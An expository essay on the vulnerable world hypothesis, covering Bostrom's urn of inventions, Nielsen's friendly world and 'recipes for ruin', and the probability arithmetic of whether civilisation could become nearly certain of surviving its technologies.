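# Can a civilisation become nearly certain that no future technology will end it, and what would preventing misuse by force require?

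## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, at some level of technological development, a civilisation organised roughly like today's will almost certainly be devastated by its own inventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and gave it its standard definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis raises the practical questions of whether people could ever become nearly certain that no such invention lies ahead and, if one does, how much surveillance and force it would take to stop everyone who might misuse it.

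Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. "By default" allows that a civilisation that has prepared itself could survive. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

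Inventions have destroyed other people's civilisations. European ocean-going ships and the military power they carried were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. But Bostrom finds no clear case of a civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove, and that the urn makes invention look far more random than it is. Bostrom had already partly conceded the point about randomness. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or strings that tie some of them together, and that many prospectors are reaching in at once. The hope of certainty depends heavily on whether someone could read the textures and learn a ball's colour before drawing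 it.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, and asks what anyone could have done about it.

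Szilard would try secrecy, as he did in real life. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret, and few would listen if he didn't explain. Physics would keep advancing regardless, and before long any inventive science student could work out the secret alone.

So he turns to Albert Einstein, and the two of them write to President Roosevelt. In reality, their letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. In the alternative history, Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The president cannot explain the ban in detail because the explanation would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. University physics departments close. The physicists who lose their posts try to guess what the danger is, and some of them guess right. One tells a friend to show off, and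 another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong. Spies carry the secret abroad, where foreign scientists are making the same discovery anyway.

Bostrom notes that when people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches one as their number grows. If, for illustration, 100 people know the secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 0.004 per cent.

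The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. No modern economy can give up metal. A government could ban glass, but shards would litter the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide batteries before the police came for them. The political will for such measures would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. In the optimistic scenario, people are by then fleeing the towns, the state is executing anyone who holds forbidden materials, and the police use informers and raid private homes. In the pessimistic scenario, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build more. Even then, the knowledge survives or a recovering civilisation rediscovers it.

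The story stipulates its physics, so it gives no evidence that anything like easy nukes exists. It does show that policy had little to do with the outcome, and that a fact about materials that nobody had chosen protected the world. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that energy would have been no obstacle, because at about five cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000.

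### The hypothesis and its thresholds

The exact wording matters, because much of the later argument turns on it. Suppose that technological development continues. Then, according to Bostrom, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" which makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The one way out is for a civilisation to leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

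- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot detect and stop forbidden acts in advance reliably enough to make them virtually impossible for an individual or small group, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves.
- Global governance is limited. No dependable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
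- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a small number would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. No event in the twentieth century reached either threshold. The two world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than 7.5 per cent of the world's population. By the estimate Bostrom cites, the Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

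Bostrom calls a stricter version the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis. It says that at some level of technology the default result is extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. For most purposes he uses a lower threshold, because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh the objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who are deeply suspicious of government surveillance would accept a great deal more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold makes certainty harder to reach, because a proof that no invention can kill everyone would not rule out inventions that kill one person in six.

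The hypothesis allows for escape from the default condition, so it does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can also close, for instance if someone develops an affordable defence. But Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, ways of organising people and ideologies, so a search limited to machines and microbes could miss black balls.

Learning that the hypothesis is false would offer little comfort, because it covers only capabilities that make devastation extremely likely. If the most dangerous technology ahead carried a 30 per cent chance of devastation, the hypothesis would be false, but the world would still be in serious trouble.

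### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a civilisational vulnerability. If the same effort could produce a disease able to kill billions from a single release, it would clearly qualify, since one success anywhere would be enough.

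Rough arithmetic shows how steep the trade-off is. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 15 per cent is close to 1.25 billion deaths.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to reach 15 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,250 |
| 10 million | about 125 |
| 100 million | 13 |
| 1 billion | 2 |

Even the top row requires only one successful attacker for every 6.6 million people, and the attackers don't need to know of one another. Bostrom thinks a new technology that let an average person kill at least a million people would be about equally likely to fall in each of these rows or to be capable of killing everyone.

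The motives he lists for such attacks include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Few extortionists want to end civilisation, but they belong in the group because hundreds of separate crimes, each aimed at one city, would add up to the same result. The size of the residual therefore depends partly on what the technology requires of its user. Ćirković similarly warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people, since its membership changes with people's experiences. Estimating its likely size is a separate and difficult problem.

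In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have what they consider good reasons to do something catastrophic. The example is a "safe first strike". By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Many strategists think peace held partly because each side could still retaliate after being hit, above all from submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whoever fired first could have annihilated the other side and come through fairly well. Even if neither government wanted war, each would have had reason to fear that the other was about to strike out of the same fear.

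In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they have an incentive to, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so that ordinary driving and heating lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Bostrom's Type-0 covers accidents that are pure bad luck, where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But in 1954 the designers of another American bomb, tested under the name Castle Bravo, predicted a yield of 6 megatonnes and got 15, because a component they had assumed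 would play no part in the reaction did. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the yield and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere. Had the makers of the first bomb known of a 1 per cent risk to the whole planet and pressed on for fear of Germany, Bostrom would count that as Type-2a. His clearer example of Type-0 is a particle-physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have put the chance of that at practically nil, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

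The role of individuals differs greatly between these types. In Type-1, a single malicious person or a small group can cause the disaster, and the case for watching everybody rests on this type. Type-2b also depends on individual behaviour, but that of ordinary people following ordinary incentives. A state can usually fine polluters after the fact, and it does little harm if a few escape. Type-2a mainly concerns relations between governments, so better control of citizens may not help and could even make wars worse. In Type-0, nobody means any harm. A perfect system for stopping malicious individuals would therefore still not prevent most of these types of disaster, but anyone who claims to be nearly certain that the urn holds no black ball has to rule out all four.

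### The friendly world hypothesis and recipes for ruin

Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, and says only that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Two years later he repeated this position for a general audience in *How vulnerable is the world?*, written with van der Merwe. The thought experiments support little more than this modest conclusion. They show that black balls are conceivable and that present institutions would cope badly with one, but they don't provide an estimate of how many there are.

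Nielsen was the first to name the opposite view, which he calls the friendly world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He calls this a very rough converse of Bostrom's claim, and both can be true. If the worst future technology would kill a fifth of humanity and the rest would rebuild, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold and friendly by Nielsen's.

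Nielsen thinks most people who work in science and technology assume the friendly world without having argued for it, as he did for most of his life. To challenge that assumption, he describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain covered by a thin inert coating. Nothing there ever burns, and the inhabitants have no notion of fire. Once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, anybody could start a fire that spreads across the sands and consumes everything it reaches. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows that the inhabitants' lack of suspicion was not evidence that they were safe.

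Such a fire would be what he calls a recipe for ruin. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines the term most fully, as a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today. Whether a procedure counts as a recipe for ruin depends on a society's existing defences as well as the laws of physics. A germ that is deadly to one population may do little harm to another that has immunity, and a weapon is less dangerous if the defence against it came first. Nielsen also allows for "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else a society had built.

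"Recipe for ruin" is a narrower term than "black ball". A recipe for ruin is a Type-1 danger, so the term excludes wars between great powers and slow accumulations of harm. People have nonetheless tended to merge the two ideas. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, by which it means a cheap technology able to end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. That threshold is far higher than 15 per cent, so people who argue about "the" hypothesis may be arguing about different ones.

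Nielsen himself thinks that under present institutions someone is likely to discover recipes for ruin one day. He admits that this rests largely on intuition, which he thinks varies with training: physicists and chemists, unlike most economists, have seen simple rules produce shocking results. More recently, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) has argued that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has brought world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. On this view the answer depends on institutions as much as on discoveries, and a judgement that the world is safe would apply only to a particular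 time.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) raised this worry before any of these terms existed. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, he argued that the danger lay in technological power as such, not in any one perverse invention. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. He estimated that even military secrecy kept them apart for perhaps half a decade. A ban on a particular technology would have to hold worldwide, and he thought an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. The essay discusses nuclear war and deliberate control of the climate, which are dangers from states, and does not mention lone attackers. Von Neumann wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and thought that only relative safety was possible, through a long run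 of small, correct decisions. He considered it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance.

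## What would have to be shown, and how surely

Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, but how unreasonable it is depends on what the recipe has to guarantee. The claim that no black ball will end civilisation has at least four versions, each of which needs different evidence:

- Impossibility: no black ball is physically possible.
- Unreachability: black balls may be possible, but no search could ever find one.
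- Avoidance: a search could find one, but people will steer research so that nobody does.
- Resilience: people may find one, but civilisation will withstand it.

Any of these would be enough for safety if it held without exception. Impossibility and unreachability, if true, would stay true whatever people did, but avoidance and resilience depend on institutions, so a society could have them and later lose them. Nielsen argues that no society, human or otherwise, can make itself permanently safe, and that each has to keep making itself safe as new dangers appear.

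A civilisation would also survive if each black ball were either never found or withstood once found. This combined claim is weaker than any of the four, so it should be the easiest to establish.

### Why impossibility is badly posed

Nielsen argues that danger depends on a society's defences as well as on physics, whereas the impossibility claim is about physics alone. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws, although the chemistry of burning is the same. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The order in which technologies arrive matters for the same reason. In Nielsen's example, a missile shield would have very different effects depending on whether it arrived before or after several rival powers had deployed intercontinental missiles.

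So nobody can judge inventions safe or dangerous one at a time. The danger depends on the whole collection of technologies and on the laws and institutions around it. Nielsen therefore restates the vulnerable world hypothesis as a claim about which collections people are likely to pass through. He also notes that moderately concerning discoveries can combine into something much worse. A thousand inventions, each harmless alone, form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a proof of safety would have to cover those too.

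This objection applies to only part of the impossibility claim, because a dominant recipe for ruin would be dangerous in almost any surroundings. Nielsen gives the example of a cheap way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes "grey goo", meaning tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, more seriously. He thinks something like it has already happened twice, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

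"No dominant recipe is physically possible" is therefore at least a definite statement. To establish it, physicists would need an argument that covered every arrangement of matter, including those nobody has imagined. A limit on how much energy one person can supply would not be enough, because a small trigger can release energy already stored, as it would on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sands. An experiment could not confirm the statement either. Somebody could refute the friendly world hypothesis by inventing a cheap device that killed everyone, but Nielsen notes that even this would not show the outcome had been near-inevitable.

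### Unreachability and technological maturity

There are so many possible designs that it seems at first that a civilisation-ending one might never be found. A device that involved just 300 independent yes-or-no choices would have about 2 × 10^90 versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen thinks it almost obvious that most possible technologies will never be discovered, no matter how much intelligence or computing power people apply.

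But exploring only a tiny part of the space doesn't protect people if the dangerous designs are in that part. Nielsen gives the example of a hypothetical form of water that would destabilise ordinary water. Molecules jostling at random for billions of years have tried only a minute fraction of the possible configurations, whereas an adversary who understood water deeply could concentrate on the problematic ones. An argument that ruinous designs are unreachable would have to show that they are hard to find even for someone who knows what to look for. That is conceivable, since a procedure can be easy to follow and still very hard to discover, but the size of the space alone doesn't show it.

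The idea of technological maturity suggests the opposite. A civilisation is technologically mature when it has attained nearly all the productive capacity and control over nature that are feasible. It would then have little left to discover, and if it had not found a black ball by that point, it might conclude that the urn was nearly empty.

The two ideas conflict less than they seem to. Maturity concerns capabilities, and engineers could come close to the best possible batteries or medicines after trying only a tiny share of the possible designs. Because the rest would remain untried, maturity would not prove that the urn was safe. One working design is enough to cure a disease, but people are safe only if no ruinous design is within anyone's reach, including those nobody has tried.

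Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity. He thinks, for instance, that protection against nuclear explosions may never be possible. A vulnerability of that kind would be permanent unless technology regressed.

### What avoidance and resilience would need

To avoid black balls, somebody would have to recognise which lines of research lead towards them early enough to stop that research. They would also have to show that the restraint would hold in every country for as long as the danger lasted, because a single lapse could do permanent damage. In favour of avoidance, Nielsen argues that although early inventions may be close to inevitable, later research can go in so many directions that institutions affect which ones people take.

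Bostrom thinks steering could help even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence is ready. If the defence takes 20 years, civilisation has a 67 per cent chance of lasting until then. If it takes five, the chance is 90 per cent.

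A claim of resilience requires evidence that defences work. Engineers can collect such evidence for known dangers, but the claim also covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet. Defensive technology offers little hope against dominant recipes, which only avoidance can deal with. For the combined claim to hold, people would therefore have to keep everyone away from the dominant recipes and defend against the rest. Neither task requires a survey of all possible technologies, but people would have to keep up both indefinitely.

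### The arithmetic of near-certainty

A claim of near-certainty must specify a probability of survival and the period it covers. That probability depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in one interval, such as a century, given survival up to then. If the hazards in successive centuries are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of surviving n centuries is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If the hazard is constant at h, this is (1 − h)ⁿ.

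A civilisation that faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. If the risk is 1 in a million, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 centuries. The top row of the table uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, which *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes as an example of pessimism.

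| Constant risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Survive 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |

When the required probability of survival is high, the acceptable risk per period is roughly the total acceptable risk divided by the number of periods. Someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure of surviving ten centuries can accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per century. For 1,000 centuries, the limit is about 1 in 100,000 per century. The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's lower threshold of devastation, where "survival" means never losing 15 per cent of the population to a single event.

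These sums assume that the hazard is known. In practice people would be unsure of it, which would limit how confident they could be of surviving. Suppose investigators are 99 per cent confident that the hazard is 1 in a million per century, but allow a 1 per cent chance that they are wrong and it is 1 in 100. Their overall probability of surviving 1,000 centuries is then just under 99 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the possible mistake. To raise that probability much, they would need better reasons to trust the estimate, because lowering the estimate itself would barely help.

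If the hazard is constant and above zero, however small, the probability of surviving for ever is zero. When a hazard h is small, the logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h, so the logarithm of the overall chance of survival is close to minus the sum of the hazards. As long as no single hazard equals 1, the probability of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number.

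A hazard that halves each century meets this condition. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the risks add up to 20 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent. If it starts at 1 in 6, the chance is about 70 per cent. For the chance to reach 99 per cent, the first century's risk could be no higher than about 1 in 200.

A hazard can also fall steadily and still fail the test. Suppose it is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third and so on, always 10 per cent divided by the number of the century. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, though very slowly, so the chance of survival sinks towards zero. It is about 47 per cent after 1,000 centuries and 24 per cent after a million.

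Survival for ever is a stricter standard than anyone needs, since natural causes would eventually end the species anyway. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. A 99 per cent chance of survival over 1,000 centuries allows a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per century, which is already more than ten times stricter than that upper bound.

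### Whether risk can fall that far

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which the risk is low and stays low. He and others suppose that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, which lets them reconcile a dangerous present with hopes of a long future. On this view the risk stays high for perhaps a few centuries, then becomes very low if civilisation survives.

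Thorstad examines how demanding this supposition is. He argues against the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his models apply equally to how sure anyone could be of survival. With a constant risk r per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is four at 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. If instead the risk is 20 per cent per century during the time of perils and very low afterwards, the chance of getting through the perils is 64 per cent if they last two centuries, 11 per cent if they last ten and about 1 in 70,000 if they last fifty. Even one century at that risk limits the probability of long-term survival to 80 per cent. People who believe the present is this dangerous therefore cannot be nearly certain that civilisation will survive, though their descendants might be.

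Thorstad finds little reason to expect the drop. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, which is also a reason to expect later technologies to be worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues that it might acquire as a whole, such as patience and unity. On unity, Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. A single world state would answer for at most twenty times as many people as each of their governments does now, so it could give safety at most twenty times as much importance. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent per century to 1 in 100,000 would mean dividing it by 20,000. He also doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

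Ćirković and others look to space settlement instead. Thorstad accepts that it would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. A pathogen or a hostile machine able to overcome everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. The distances between stars would give better protection, but only after many millennia. Thorstad deliberately leaves open the possibility that advanced AI will put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. His objections show that the optimists have not made their case, but they do not rule out a fall in the risk.

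### The growth model

Thorstad considers Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best for a time of perils. Their model treats safety as a luxury. As people grow richer, they become willing to give up more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. In the model, risk first rises with technology and then falls as safety spending overtakes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

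In the model, technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society could consume. A planner chooses x, the fraction of that potential which people consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either through spending or by banning risky methods of production. The hazard rate is k · A^α · x^β, where k is a constant. If x is fixed, better technology raises the hazard, because α is positive. But β is larger than α, so society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety. The planner discounts the future and maximises expected well-being.

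The outcome depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit, and when γ is higher the value drops faster. The planner spends nothing on safety until a certain date, and the hazard climbs. After that date, if γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially, so the total risk is finite and civilisation may last. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total risk to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1.

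They illustrate the curve with γ at 1.5, growth and discounting at 2 per cent a year, and a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard begins to fall in about 25 years, and the probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Their formulas imply that the hazard eventually halves about every 170 years. By a rough calculation on the same figures, people living some 900 years after the peak could be 99 per cent sure that technology would never end civilisation. This safety requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption. The share they keep shrinks by about 1.2 per cent a year in the long run, towards zero, but technology grows fast enough for actual consumption to keep rising.

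So even with ideal policy, near-certainty is possible only after a long and dangerous wait. It also depends on the assumption that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if it does not, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. A dominant recipe for ruin that no amount of spending could suppress would violate this assumption, so the model cannot be evidence that no such recipe exists.

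Thorstad criticised an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone and in which risk depended on consumption rather than technology. He objected that the greatest dangers come from technology, and that safety research can itself create risks. Methods for deflecting asteroids from the Earth, for example, could also steer them towards it. In the joint version, risk depends on technology, and its authors believe that it withstands his criticism. Aschenbrenner had warned in the earlier paper that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert under some conditions. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that paper, called its conclusions "not very robust" to changes in the assumptions.

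Thorstad's other objection was that governments don't choose the best policy. Every country benefits from safety that others pay for, so all of them tend to spend too little. In a 2019 online discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant said that states may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich their people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. It adds that a powerful AI's values might become fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. The model therefore supports the claim that the risk can fall fast enough if money can still buy safety and the world spends it sensibly.

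The danger may also come from having technologies or from discovering them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first state risk and the second transition risk, and they cite Bostrom's urn, in which each ball drawn is a new technology, as an example of transition risk. If all the danger came from discovery, a civilisation that stopped discovering technologies would be perfectly safe. If each discovery carried a fixed risk, faster discovery would bring the danger forward without changing the total. Under state risk, a civilisation that stands still faces the same hazard every year until disaster strikes. They suggest that returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

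The real world contains both kinds of risk. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A halt to invention would leave today's nuclear arsenals in place, so it could not by itself make long-term survival nearly certain.

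## What survival so far can show

People have been inventing things for tens of thousands of years, and none of their inventions has ended civilisation. This record is the simplest reason to think the hazard is low, and it requires no theory about which technologies are dangerous. The mathematics for judging how much confidence it can support dates back about 250 years.

### The rule of succession

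Suppose the urn is very large and an unknown fraction θ of its balls are safe. Someone with no other information might treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given θ, the probability of n safe draws in a row is θⁿ. Averaged over all values of θ, this comes to 1/(n + 1), and for n + m safe draws it comes to 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next m draws are all safe, given that the first n were:

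(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For a single further draw, this becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the rule to a paper of 1774. After 1,000 safe draws, the rule gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the next one is safe.

That high probability applies only to the next draw. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the next m draws will all be safe, we need n + 1 to equal 999m, or about 999 past draws for each future one. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that if 100 instances have all turned out alike and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same. For the urn, that means a 9 per cent chance that the next 1,000 draws will all be safe. If n stays fixed, this chance falls towards zero as m grows.

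Nobody knows what should count as one draw. It could be a patent, a scientific paper or one of a few dozen great breakthroughs. The choice makes little difference when the numbers are large, because the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. If people go on to make as many inventions as they have made in all of history, the chance that all of them are safe is about 50 per cent. The chance stays above 99.9 per cent only until the total number of inventions has grown by about 0.1 per cent. If that total doubled every 25 years, it would grow by 0.1 per cent in about 13 days.

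### How the prior decides the answer

Under a uniform prior, no number of safe draws can show that the urn holds no black balls. That would require θ to be exactly 1, and a uniform prior over a continuous range gives any single value zero probability. A finite urn helps little, as the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts his result that, if every possible mixture is equally likely at first, the chance that all N balls are safe after m safe draws is (m + 1)/(N + 1). With a million balls in the urn, someone would have to draw about 999,000 safe ones to be 99.9 per cent sure that all of them are safe.

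Scientists are often confident of general laws on much less evidence than that. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys therefore proposed giving a general law its own share of the prior probability, and in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a specific version. Suppose "no black balls" starts with a probability of one half, and the uniform prior gets the other half. If there are no black balls, n safe draws are certain, whereas under the uniform prior their probability is only 1/(n + 1). Observing n safe draws therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "no black balls" by n + 1. After 1,000 safe draws its probability is 99.9 per cent, and this time the figure covers every future draw.

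This result depends on comparing "no black balls" with a very implausible alternative. Under the uniform prior, half the balls are black on average, which nobody familiar with inventions would believe. Suppose the alternative is instead that one ball in a million is black. The probability of 1,000 safe draws is then 99.9 per cent, so drawing them raises the probability of "no black balls" only from 50 to 50.025 per cent.

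| Alternative to "no black balls" | Probability of "no black balls" after 1,000 safe draws | Safe draws needed to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 99.9% | about 1,000 |
| 1 ball in 1,000 is black | 73% | about 6,900 |
| 1 ball in 1 million is black | 50.025% | about 6.9 million |
| About 1 in 1 million on average, exact fraction unknown | 50.025% | about 1 billion |

The last row uses a formula from Wagenmakers and colleagues for alternatives close to the general law. It requires far more draws than the row above because the unknown fraction could be much smaller than one in a million, and a smaller fraction takes more draws to rule out.

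A person who accepted one of the last two rows could still feel safe for a while. If one ball in a million is black, the chance that every draw is safe is 99.9 per cent over the next 1,000 draws and 37 per cent over the next million.

De Morgan treated such probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise. A good physical reason why no invention could be ruinous would raise them more than any number of safe draws. But other knowledge can also lower them. Bostrom mentions some possible exceptions to the clean record, including the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests. He adds that if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions, some species have driven themselves extinct, for example by becoming too specialised. None of these was a black ball for all of humanity. But one black ball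 among 1,000 draws would double the estimated risk of the next draw, to about 0.2 per cent, and reduce the probability of "no black balls" to zero.

### Whether the next draw is like the last

All of these calculations assume that the draws are alike. The philosopher Karl Popper found a general reason why a record cannot establish this. If two hypotheses both predict the evidence with certainty, the evidence raises the probability of each by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of his examples. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Someone who looks only in Raleigh can see any number of white swans without learning which hypothesis is true.

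For the urn, the rival hypotheses might be "no invention is ruinous" and "no invention is ruinous until technology passes a level it has not yet reached". Both fit all of history so far. Popper called his result "shattering" for the idea that people learn general laws by raising their probability, though other philosophers disagreed. The usual defence is to give contrived hypotheses a low prior probability. This works well for the swans, but it is not contrived to suppose that later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones, since the weapons of 1960 were far more destructive than those of 1900.

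A long record of the wrong kind can mislead even experts. During the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen uses the story to show how absurd the bomb seemed to people who didn't know nuclear physics. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, which work differently from an atomic bomb.

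Another argument for safety is based on what has not happened in nature. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, ice-nine is a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. The argument is that such ice cannot form easily, because otherwise it would have formed by chance at some point in billions of years and nobody would be alive today. The same reasoning seems to rule out nuclear weapons that are easy to make.

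Nielsen finds this reasonable in some respects, but his point that a directed search can find what chance misses applies here too. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the oceans' 5 × 10^46 or so water molecules had entered a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years. Together they would have tried about 6 × 10^75 arrangements, while a design with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 340 trillion times as many possible versions. A designer who understood the structure well enough to settle each choice separately would need at most 300 tests.

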